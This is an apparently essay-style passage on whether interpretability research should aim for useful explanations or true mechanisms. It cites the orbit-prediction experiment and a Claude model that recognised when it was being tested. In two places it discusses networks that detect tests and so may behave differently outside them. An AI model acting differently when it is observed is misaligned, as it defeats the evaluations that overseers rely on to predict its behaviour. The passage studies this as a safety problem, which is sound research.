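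In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for the real goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, and developing new ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when people were testing it. In that work, the simple method of adding numbers to the model's activations was more effective than complex methods.

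Critics worry that such standards leave no room for understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that research on a network's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them, so only work that beats those methods survives, even if nobody learns how the network works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected instead that people can rarely foresee how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. This is a reason to support some research without a clear use, as Orgad and colleagues also do, but it doesn't help decide which of two explanations is correct.

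Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, though not as the goal of explanation. On their view, an explanation that helps with a new task is therefore more likely to be true. As with repairs, how much more likely depends on whether a false explanation would have helped just as much.

### Cases that nobody has tried

Realists in this debate think an explanation should describe the mechanism a network actually uses, whatever else the explanation is good for. Their main argument is that success on known cases doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar ones.

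The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that supports this argument. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a neural network on them. The network predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the forces on the planets, its answers made no sense, and implied a different law of gravity depending on which data the researchers looked at. The network seemed to rely on a patchwork of rules that worked for the solar systems in its training data. An astronomer could safely use it to predict where those planets will be next month, but it would not be safe for sending a rocket to the moon.

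The experiment concerns a network as a model of the world, but using a simplified description of a network raises a similar problem. Suppose that a description helps engineers remove a fault in every case they try. If the description is also a patchwork, they have no reason to expect it to work on other kinds of input. The problem is worst for a network that can detect when people are testing it, because every case the engineers try is a test, and they mainly want to know what the network will do outside tests.

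A pragmatist can answer that researchers should vary the proxy tasks more, and that a method that keeps working on new kinds of cases deserves some trust even if nobody knows why it works. This is reasonable when failures are frequent enough to show up and do little enough harm that researchers can learn from them. It doesn't help with a catastrophe that happens once in 100 million inputs, because no realistic set of tasks will include it. To say anything about such a case, researchers have to reason from what they know about how the network works.

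But a true explanation may also fail on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a researcher correctly finds that a network's answer passes through one group of units on every input she has studied. On a different kind of input, the network may use another group that was inactive until then. If she applies her explanation there, her prediction will be wrong. To avoid this mistake, she must also learn what makes the network switch from one group to the other.
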